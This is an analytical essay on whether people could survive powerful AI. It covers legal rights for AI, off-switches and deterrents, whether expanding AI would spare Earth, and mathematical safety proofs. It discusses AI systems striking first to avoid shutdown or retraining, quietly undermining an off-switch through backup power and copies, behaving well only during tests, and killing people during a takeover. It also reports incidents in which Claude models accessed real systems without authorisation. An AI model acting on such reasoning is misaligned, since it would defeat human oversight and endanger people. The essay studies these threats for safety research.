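*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* tests Hanson's idea by examining whether law would still work among agents with no sympathy for one another. It describes law as an agreement among a very large group to side with anyone whom others try to dominate. A would-be thief then has to persuade members who hold most of the group's power to change sides at the same time, and anyone he approaches may report him. This doesn't require kindness, and even the powerless can be protected as long as enough strong agents uphold the law among themselves.

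The law would protect people less reliably if a clear line separated them from AI systems. If everyone can see who counts as human, AI systems could turn against people without conspiring, because each could expect the others to do the same. They would also have little reason to fear being next, since there might be no equally obvious line between one AI system and another. The strong could agree to rewrite the law so that it no longer covered people, and keep the rest. The post therefore recommends blurring the line, with many kinds of robots, people who are part machine, and one set of laws for all of them.

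A commenter on Hanson's second post objected that there have been many genocides in the past 200 years. Hanson had already said that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he could answer that genocides tend to occur along such divisions. That answer is not very comforting, because the division between humans and software may be one of the clearest ever. Hanson's argument also relies on coordination being difficult, but copies of a single AI system might coordinate easily.

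### Rights for AI as a peace treaty

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to use law differently, by giving AI systems rights. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If the owner discovers that its goals differ somewhat from his, he will want to switch it off or retrain it. A capable system would expect this and have a reason to strike first, and people who expected that would have a reason to strike even sooner.

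Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, along with the rights to own property and to sue for damage, because contracts would be of little use without them. People and AI systems could then make ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. In the model, each bargain earns both sides 3 points, so after 1,667 bargains each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have got by attacking. A treaty against attacking would not protect people, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful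 attack. A simple right not to be switched off would not protect them either. People would lose roughly as much from it as the AI system gained, so the system could expect them to take it back when that suited them.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more bargains are needed to make trade worth more than an attack. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If an AI system gains 3 points per bargain but values each bargain 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points, while an attack is worth 5,000. For trade to be worth more, the discount would have to be below 0.06 per cent per bargain. The same problem arises if the system expects to stop needing people. With 1,000 useful bargains left, it can expect only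 3,000 points from trade, which is again less than it would gain from an attack.

Some evidence from human conflicts also supports the proposal. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases each side still had something to offer the other, and people might have nothing to offer a self-sufficient AI.

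Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict, each will want to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because giving up the chance to exploit them would be a convincing sign of peaceful intentions. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that an AI with property would have something to lose in a revolution, though he accepts that some goals would lead an AI to revolt whatever rights it had.

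AI systems could use their rights to get rich, and their wealth to become so powerful that they no longer had any reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as not improving themselves without human oversight. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely or a general right to privacy. If the first systems considered for rights could already defeat humanity without loss to themselves, Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would make no difference, because humans would be "dead either way."

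Salib and Goldstein argue that this law matters even when one side has more power, because judges, police officers and company directors do follow it, and AI companies will not give their old models bank accounts unless the law requires it. This is a good argument while people still do those jobs. If AI systems did them, there would be a stronger case that the more powerful side would do as it likes.

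Law is another promise backed by an institution. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* accepts that people would be better off than before AI if laws still bound AI systems after people had lost their leverage. If Hanson is right that AI systems would uphold such laws for their own benefit, the hazard rate might stay low for a long time. He gives no reason to think it would fall towards zero, so indefinite survival would need a further argument.

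### Threats and vetoes

People might also try to keep enough force of their own that attacking them would not be worthwhile, even if they could not win. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20 per cent of everything and leave each side with an even chance of taking the rest. Each side could expect to get 40 per cent of the original total on average, so both would do better with a peaceful division that gave each of them more than that.

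The same reasoning shows how reliable an emergency off-switch would have to be. Suppose people hold 5 per cent of the world's resources and AI systems hold 95 per cent. If the AI systems attack, they lose everything if the switch works and get everything if it fails. With a 6 per cent chance of the switch working, they would end up with 94 per cent on average, which is less than they already have. In this simple case, the chance of the switch working only has to be greater than people's share of resources to make an attack a losing bet.

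Salib and Goldstein also suggest a "dead hand", a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if people lost a war. They took the idea from a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles even if the leadership was dead. AI systems would lose something they valued highly, while people could get by on older chips.

These threats would weaken as AI became self-sufficient. An AI system with its own power stations could keep running if people cut off the grid. With spare chips in storage and copies of itself in many countries, it might also survive the off-switch and the dead hand. If it reduced the switch's chance of working from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, its average result from attacking would rise to 99 per cent, and people holding 5 per cent would no longer be safe. It could prepare without doing anything suspicious, since hospitals also have backup generators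 and a company that bought extra power and storage for its AI would probably call it sensible planning.

A veto is also useful only if people are willing to use it. The people of the imagined city could not switch off their system without cutting themselves off too, and the system would know that. Even an unused veto can be dangerous, because an AI system that people can shut down at any moment has a reason to disable them first, and a dead hand could go off by mistake.

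For most of history, crowds have also been able to block their rulers' decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe revolution as the last resort that makes governments listen. They worry that AI could help a government predict unrest and break it up before it became a threat. Salib and Goldstein would reply that the outcome depends on the balance between the two sides, so people could keep pace by investing in better defences. But if people relied on AI to design and run those defences, they would first have to know they could trust it.

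A deterrent can limit the hazard rate for as long as it works. To certify that limit as an engineer certifies a dam, people would need to know how likely the off-switch was to work against an opponent that had been preparing for it, and they could not learn that by testing.

According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, an AI's self-interest is enough to protect people only while its dependence on them and its losses from fighting them add up to more than the share of resources that people need. Controlling chips and data centres, which some researchers have proposed as a way to govern AI, would help by giving people leverage over it. If dependence falls to zero, the losses from fighting must exceed that share by themselves. An enormous economy would make this easier, because people would need only a small fraction of it. But as AI systems got better at fighting,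 their losses could shrink too, and people would be safe only while the share they need shrank faster.

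## Would AI systems that expand into space leave the Earth alone?

People would be safer from a self-sufficient AI if they needed only a tiny share of the resources it could use, and an economy that spread beyond the Earth would shrink that share faster than anything else. Some supporters of rapid AI development find this reassuring. The solar system holds far more energy and raw material than the Earth does, so AI systems that could work in space would seem to have little reason to fight people over farmland.

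### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in every direction, so at the Earth's distance its light passes through an imaginary sphere about 150 million kilometres in radius. The Earth catches only the light that falls on a disc with the planet's own radius, about 6,400 kilometres. If R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, the Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

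πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6,370 km ÷ 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could therefore leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and lose almost no energy. Making the collectors 1 per cent more efficient would gain it about 20 million times as much energy as it lost through the gap.

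The Earth matters more as a source of rock and metal. It has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so machines that wanted building material in the inner solar system would find much of it here. The Earth's mass is trivial only next to the Sun's, which is about 330,000 times greater. As *On Eating the Sun* points out, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and an ideal computer would need mass. Sparing the Earth therefore becomes a small sacrifice only after machines can work on an enormous scale in space.

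### Would an AI pay even a small price?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI's ability to spare the Earth at little sacrifice is no reason to expect it to do so. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone. He compares such an AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. If the Sun's output were that fortune, the sunlight reaching the Earth would be $77. Arnault could easily send $77 to any stranger who asked, but he would have to want to, and his wealth is no reason to expect that he does.

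An AI with no interest in life on Earth would be slightly worse off for leaving a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, and would get nothing in return. People could not expect to buy that sunlight, for the same reason that comparative advantage does not guarantee them a living wage.

All this assumes that an AI would want all of the sunlight, rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also create a more energetic one to do its work. And an AI that ended up with a hundred different goals would want all of the sunlight if more energy always served at least one of them a little better.

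Readers objected to Yudkowsky's use of Arnault as an example. One commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, or around 0.1 per cent of his wealth. That percentage is roughly two million times the share of the Sun's light that the Earth would need. Another commenter pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which seems easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because Arnault gives to causes he cares about. But the question is then whether the AI cares about people, rather than how much sunlight it would have to give up, and an AI that cared even slightly might give up so small a share.

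### Would slight concern for people be enough?

Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them, for instance by using the living world as fuel or leaving it to freeze in the dark. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that complete indifference is not very likely. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a very weak preference about whether people lived would determine whether it killed them.

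Christiano reckons that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, to help aliens, or to respect gods they were fairly sure did not exist. He thinks that minds form preferences in a messy way, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. Yudkowsky's AI with a hundred goals could be good news here, because the more varied an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that one of them concerns people.

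Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates how many people would die if AI systems with the wrong goals seized effectively all power. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the systems would have at least some small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After adding other ways that people might die, including the takeover itself, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

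A small motive to spare people could fail to protect them in several ways. An impatient AI might care a great deal about avoiding even a short delay. AI systems racing each other might all want to spare people, but none might risk slowing down first. Or an AI might never act on the motive, much as people and organisations neglect easy, minor aims that have nothing to do with their main work.

An AI with a small motive to save people might also do so without saving the Earth. Greenblatt thinks preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would take less, and keeping them only as uploads would take less still, perhaps around a trillionth. He counts uploading as death if the person would not have agreed to it on reflection.

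Soares answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He thinks an AI that cared about "something like humans" might well not keep the humans it found. People who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, and an AI might likewise replace humanity with a version it liked better. In a milder example, people are fond of pugs but have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

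In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares added that small differences between what an AI does and what its makers want could become very large once the AI was more capable. For example, an AI trained to please people might, with enough power, prefer simulated people who praised it all day. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought that outcome much more likely than real concern for people, so he gave only about a 1 per cent chance that training would leave an AI with a motive to spare them.

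Christiano and Soares mostly agree about how much an AI would give up by leaving the Earth alone. They disagree about whether an AI that cared a little would care about actual people continuing to live as they chose. Nobody has built a superintelligence whose behaviour could settle this, and today's AI systems are poor evidence because they have never had the power to replace people with something they preferred. Humans are the only example of a very capable species that shows some concern for weaker ones, and they have created national parks but also driven species extinct.

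### The danger while industry is still on Earth

The Earth's tiny share of sunlight is a reason to leave the planet alone only once AI systems can collect the rest. Before then, they would do nearly all their mining, manufacturing and computing on Earth, so leaving it alone would mean giving up almost everything they had. Christiano therefore thinks pollution from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible and much more important danger than a shell of collectors around the Sun.

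Cleaner technology cannot eliminate heat pollution, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how much this heat would warm a planet. Today the effect is negligible. People use about 20 terawatts, which adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases they have released.

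The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, around 120,000 terawatts. If energy use grew 600 times, from 20 to 12,000 terawatts, the waste heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. A planet has to radiate as much heat as it receives, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam's formula therefore becomes:

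ΔT = T × [(1 + H ÷ A)^¼ − 1]

Here T is the Earth's average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin (15 °C), H is the waste heat and A is the absorbed sunlight. If H is a tenth of A, the warming is 288 × (1.1^¼ − 1), or about 7 °C. Setting T to 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space, gives about 6 °C. Either figure is roughly the temperature difference between the last ice age and today. The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground and warmer air that holds more water vapour, which would probably increase the warming.

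Humanity would probably survive 7 °C of warming, though many people might die. But if energy use had already grown 600-fold, a little over three more doublings would make the waste heat equal to all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. By the same formula, the average temperature would then be about 70 °C.

If energy use grew 1 per cent a year, it would take more than six centuries to increase 600-fold. An industry run by robots might grow much faster. If its energy use doubled every year, the same increase would take less than ten years.

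How much an industry would heat the Earth depends partly on where its energy comes from. Nuclear power stations, and satellites that beamed power down from space, would add heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, and add heat mainly because they reflect less of it. But to produce 12,000 terawatts, they would have to cover about twice the Earth's land area, assuming the same efficiency and sunlight as for the solar farms that might compete with cropland. An industry that relied on them would therefore take over farmland long before it made the Earth too hot for people.

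AI systems would have reason to limit the heat, because chips need cooling and a hotter planet makes this harder. A single AI in charge of everything might therefore move its industry into space early. Rival systems might not, because each would get all the output from its own power stations while sharing the warming with everyone else.

Conflict could kill people at this stage too. Christiano thinks war between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, since each might take whatever it needed to win. A weaker AI might also kill large numbers of people during the takeover because it had no gentler way to ensure victory. The abundant energy of other stars would not protect people in either case.

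### How quickly machines could spread

If machines could leave the Earth quickly, this dangerous period might be short. The best-known calculation of how fast they might expand is in *Eternity in six hours*, which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wrote to help explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. They argued that any civilisation able to settle the stars could also reach other galaxies. In their design, machines take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, then use the swarm's power to launch self-replicating probes.

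Mercury suits the purpose because it is close to the Sun, contains a lot of metal and has weak gravity. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A third of the sunlight they catch becomes useful energy, and a tenth of that energy launches material off the planet. Half the material can become collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit.

Under these assumptions, the work would speed up because each collector would power the launch of material for many more. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight. It could supply about 300 million watts for lifting material, enough to launch 33 kilograms a second at 9 million joules per kilogram. In five years it would launch about 5 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg allow nearly 4 kilograms of reflector for each square metre, so half of that material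 would make roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Each of those square kilometres could do the same, and after six such rounds the collectors would surround the Sun. In their own simulation, the work takes 31 years, and most of Mercury disappears in the last four.

A swarm that grew so fast would give people on Earth little warning, because for most of the project it would block too little sunlight to matter. Once it blocked a tenth of the sunlight, the Earth would cool by about 7 °C. The swarm could block the rest within a few years unless the machines left a gap for light to reach the Earth.

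The probes could be small. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak tree from soil, air and sunlight, and they assume that a machine weighing 30 grams could land on an asteroid and make more probes. With nuclear fusion rockets, each probe would weigh 15 tonnes at launch, most of it for slowing down at the other end, and would travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Launching two probes to each of the 762 million galaxies within reach would use about six hours of the Sun's output, allowing for energy losses. If each machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, a much more cautious assumption, the same launches would use more than 11,000 years of the Sun's output.

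Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything in nature and automate any task. They expect self-replicating machines and AI to become available within a few thousand years, so their 31 years start only after somebody can build equipment that does the whole job unattended. The calculation suggests that known physics allows such an expansion, but it cannot show that engineers or AI systems will find a way to do it. They describe the efficiency of their fission rockets as perhaps the weakest of their supposedly cautious assumptions.

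Machines that began on Mercury, which has no inhabitants, would need less of the Earth's rock. But the first square kilometre of panels and the first factories would have to come from the Earth, because at the start no other place would have any industry.

### What a delay would cost

Sparing people could slow this expansion. The machines might have to limit the heat they produce on Earth, avoid poisoning the air, or build factories in space that they could have built more quickly on the ground. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and Greenblatt guesses that it would probably be less than a month.

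Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* describes what is lost when expansion into space is delayed. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses the light, and every year the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach. Bostrom was concerned about the good lives that people might fail to create, but an AI could count the lost resources in the same way.

By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes launched today at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to 13.3 billion light years away. Waiting a year brings that limit about one light year closer. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the number of galaxies within reach falls by roughly 3 ÷ 13.3 billion, or 2.3 parts in ten billion. Toby Ord gives a similar figure in *The Precipice*, about one part in five billion a year.

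So a year's delay would reduce what an AI could reach by a fraction about half as large as the share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth. A month's delay would reduce it by only about two parts in a hundred billion. Losses this small would hardly discourage a patient AI with even slight concern for people from sparing them, but as Yudkowsky says, any loss at all would be enough reason for a completely indifferent AI not to.

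An AI could have strong reasons to hurry even if a short wait would put only a tiny share of galaxies out of its reach. If it valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, delaying a month would lose it about 0.8 per cent of the value of its whole future, hundreds of millions of times as much as the lost galaxies. Competition could also make it hurry. If machine industries doubled every year, an AI that started a month late would always be about 6 per cent smaller than a rival that had not waited, which might matter in a war.

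Bostrom concluded that people should care much more about safety than speed. He reckoned that, for someone who wanted as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. An AI that reasoned this way would not rush, but it might also think hard about the danger people posed to it. By the estimate above, a one-in-a-million chance that people would take everything from it would be as bad for it as a delay of more than 4,000 years.

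Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that an AI would find it easier to kill them than to guard against this for ever. Christiano replies that a fairly advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to below one in a billion. The researcher Carl Shulman adds that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people need to live.

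If they are right, a secure AI would have little reason to kill people out of fear. But people would live under permanent guard, alive but disempowered. An AI that was not yet secure might not have the resources to guard them, so the early period is again the more dangerous one.

### Simulators, aliens and other worlds

An AI might also spare people because of someone it had never encountered. Greenblatt includes such possibilities in his estimate, but in the comments on Soares's post he wrote that depending on them would be "totally insane".

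An AI that had defeated humanity might still spare the Earth because it could be in a simulation. If people somewhere kept control of their own AI systems and became very powerful, they could simulate AI systems that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that treated people kindly. An AI that had really won might not be able to tell that it was outside such a simulation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that this is a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. Other simulators might reward the opposite behaviour. The argument works only if there is good reason to think that simulators who favour people are more common than those who don't, and common enough to justify sparing the Earth.

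An AI might also expect to meet other civilisations as it spread. Another reader of the essay suggested that alien AI systems would be wary of one that had destroyed its creators, much as businesspeople avoid a partner known to have betrayed those who helped him. Keeping people alive would be a way to earn trust with few resources. The AI could also benefit directly if some aliens valued humanity, as someone might spend a dollar a year to store an inherited painting in the hope of finding a buyer. But the aliens might care only about how the AI treated those who could bargain with it or fight back. They might learn little about how it would treat an equal from its killing of people who could do neither.

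A stranger proposal is acausal trade, in which parties that can never communicate each work out what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. Comments on *acausal normalcy* suggest that each party could prove mathematically how the other would behave, without simulating it in full. Such a trade might protect people if history splits into many branches, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics holds. People might keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others. Those who kept control could devote some of their resources to what the AI in another branch wanted, in exchange for it sparing the people there.

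A reader of Greenblatt's notes doubted that people in the branches where humans kept control would have enough to offer. He argued that if AI killed everyone in this branch, the reasons would probably apply in nearly all the others too, so people would have kept control in only a few branches and could offer very little.

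## Can it be proved in advance that AI systems will protect people?

If people's survival may depend on whether a powerful AI cares about them, its builders should find out before they switch it on. Testing can't settle this. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that evaluators spent several months examining ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A mathematical proof could do better because it would cover every situation, not only those somebody thought to test.

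Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to follow the example of bridge builders. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers later developed a deeper theory of why bridges stand up, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. For AI, Dalrymple and colleagues hope for a proof that harm is impossible or, failing that, a reliable upper limit on its probability.

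### A model, a specification and a verifier

Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. For the specification "do not cause human extinction", the proof might establish that:

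P(the system causes human extinction within T years, according to the model) ≤ ε

T could be 100 years and ε one in a million. Mathematics cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, so Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave that choice to collective deliberation.

Suppose an AI system designs a virus that kills cancer cells and asks a laboratory to make it. To predict what could happen next, the world model would need detailed knowledge of human cells, even if its physics were perfect. It would also have to account for human behaviour, since a laboratory worker might steal a sample. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could contain a set of things people might do, rather than predict what each person will do. The verifier would then have to show that the virus was safe in every case. But hardly any useful virus will pass if the set includes a thief who makes the virus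 deadlier, and leaving that possibility out means the proof doesn't cover it.

Some critics think the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI is that dangerous, somebody must be able to model the world well. This is only partly convincing, because the verifier has to rule out every plan that might kill everyone, while an AI would need only one that worked. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets critics find them.

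The specification is hard to write because "do not cause human extinction" contains several vague words. "Human" may or may not include uploaded minds, and "cause" needs a baseline for comparison. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. That baseline works for the cancer virus but badly for the imagined city that can no longer run its grid without AI. People there would die if the system did nothing, so almost anything it did would look safe by comparison.

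An AI could also obey the specification while keeping only a few survivors in misery. Builders could add requirements, but nobody knows how to write the specification at the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Simple measures are risky substitutes. Medical records are now a good guide to how many people are alive, but an AI that had to keep the number of healthy records high might find it easier to falsify them than to keep patients healthy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

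The verifier has to connect the system to the other two parts. Proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes specialists a lot of work, and doing so for neural networks is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Programs that try to trick an AI into misbehaving reach only levels 4 and 5. A strong guarantee starts at level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked.

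If a proof about the whole AI system is too hard, the verifier can examine the system's proposals one at a time. The laboratory would refuse to make the virus unless the order came with a proof that the virus was safe. Another AI could search for the proof. People would not have to trust that AI, because they could check its proof, which is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do this check.

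### What engineers have built

Proofs already protect some small but important pieces of software. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components held up when experts repeatedly tried to break into real machines that used them, including a manned helicopter. The work was part of a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency.

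Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the first plan for its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. Dalrymple directed the programme, which aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its output.

ARIA later cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The cancellation did not mean that the mathematics had failed, and ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside into tools for writing and checking proofs.

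More discouragingly, the programme, which ends in late 2027, has also shifted its focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs it, explained in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

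Such a firewall could make it harder for an AI to attack a water system, but could not stop the AI from harming people in other ways. Ammann says that even for a single neural network running a power grid, it may not be practical to find a conventional proof that it will keep the grid stable. The programme hopes instead to train AI to find mathematical certificates that a small, trusted program can check. Grid stability is also far easier to define than the survival of humanity.

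### The undecidability argument

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, later version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, because doing so would require simulating a program that could run any other program, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. The argument draws on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can answer this correctly for every program.

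A program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and release a deadly virus if it found one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have searched for such a number for centuries without finding one. Nobody can know whether the program is dangerous without knowing whether the number exists.

The same trick works with any program P that does no harm itself. A new program can run P and then release the virus, so it causes harm only if P finishes. No method can correctly sort all programs into safe and harmful, because such a method could also solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

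Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state that a machine might enter. But a memory of only 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹, far more than anyone could check one by one.

But builders can avoid having to judge every program by running only those that come with a proof of safety. Checking a proof always finishes, because the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. Builders could reject the program that searches for the unusual even number without ever learning whether the number exists. They would also reject some programs that are safe but lack a proof.

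This reply is correct, so undecidability does not rule out guaranteed safe AI. But the reply does not show that any very capable AI system has a proof of safety, or that anyone could find the proof if it existed. A pocket calculator can pass the test easily, but a system that can run a country's economy might never pass. Developers would then have to choose between giving up its benefits and running it without a proof. The rule would also have to cover any programs the AI wrote, or a safe system could create an unsafe one.

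### When the proof is right and the model is wrong

A correct proof can still fail to protect people if its model of the world is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. For example, a proof about a program may assume that computer memory keeps whatever the program stores there. But an attacker can sometimes change a stored value by reading neighbouring parts of the memory very rapidly, which makes the program misbehave.

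False assumptions have already caused trouble in AI testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. If someone had proved beforehand that Claude could not harm a real company because the test was offline, the logic would have been valid, but the proof would not have protected the companies. The same partner built the tests in all four incidents, so repeating them did not independently check the setup.

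Even a small chance of error in the model adds up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof covers n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the specification will hold with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 per day, this guaranteed minimum is about 96 per cent over a year but less than 3 per cent over a century. The true chance of safety could be much higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but the proof would no longer be a reason to think so.

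Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore monitor the world for signs that the model was wrong, and approve a system for a limited period before verifying it again. If something went wrong, a backup would take over, since switching off a self-driving car in traffic could kill its passengers. The backup would need its own proof, and in the imagined city it would have to be able to run the whole grid.

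Even a perfect proof about one company's AI would leave people exposed to everyone else's. If nine companies each proved that their systems had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and a tenth released a dangerous system without a proof, most of the danger would come from the tenth. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a technical solution is not enough unless the whole world adopts it. They hope that proofs would make treaties easier to enforce, because a country could check a rival's proof without trusting the rival. But Ammann points out that whoever checks the proof also needs to know that it applies to the system actually in use.

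A verified AI might instead defend people against unverified ones. The requirement "do not cause human extinction" would be too weak for this, because a system could satisfy it by standing aside while a rival killed everyone. "Prevent human extinction" would require the system to defeat opponents its builders had never seen, and the world model would have to include those opponents. This requirement might also give the system a reason to take control of the world, since that could be the surest way to stop a rival.

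### A thousand generations

AI systems do not last long before better ones replace them, so a proof about one system would not protect people for ever. Suppose each generation designs the next, and each handover has a probability of 0.999 of preserving the goal of protecting people. The chance that the goal survives 1,000 handovers is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A thousand handovers would take 1,000 years at one generation a year, but less than 20 years if AI systems redesigned themselves every week.

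This calculation assumes that the handovers are independent, so each carries the same 1-in-1,000 risk however well the earlier ones went. But they might not be independent. For example, there might be a 1-in-1,000 chance that the method for passing on goals has a flaw that ruins the first handover, and otherwise it always works. The first handover would be just as risky, but the goal would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving any number of handovers. Nobody has seen enough generations of AI to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

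Error-checking could make the goal of protecting people last much longer, but not for ever. Suppose the old generation of AI systems stays in charge until an independent checker has examined the new one, and the checker catches 99 of every 100 failures. The old generation discards any successor that fails and tries again. This cuts the risk per handover to about 1 in 100,000 and makes the goal last about 100 times as long. The goal then has a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 generations, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000.

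The checker might also share the blind spots of the systems it examines. If it missed half of all failures, the goal would have only about a 61 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 generations. This concern already applies, because developers use AI to check AI. When Anthropic looked for further security incidents, it used Claude to review 9.2 million records of its models' actions.

An AI that only copied itself could detect nearly every error by comparing the two files bit by bit. Preserving a goal is harder when the successor is more capable, because it is a different program and scientists cannot yet determine its goals from its code. A formal specification would help, because each generation would have to meet the original wording and not merely resemble its predecessor. This would prevent small changes from building up unnoticed. But every generation would inherit any mistake in that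 wording, and some institution would have to keep the specification in force throughout.

### What developers claim in 2026

AI companies do not claim to have proofs that their most capable systems will protect people. The strongest documents they now propose are safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. A safety case can include a proof, but it can also rely on tests, experience and expert opinion.

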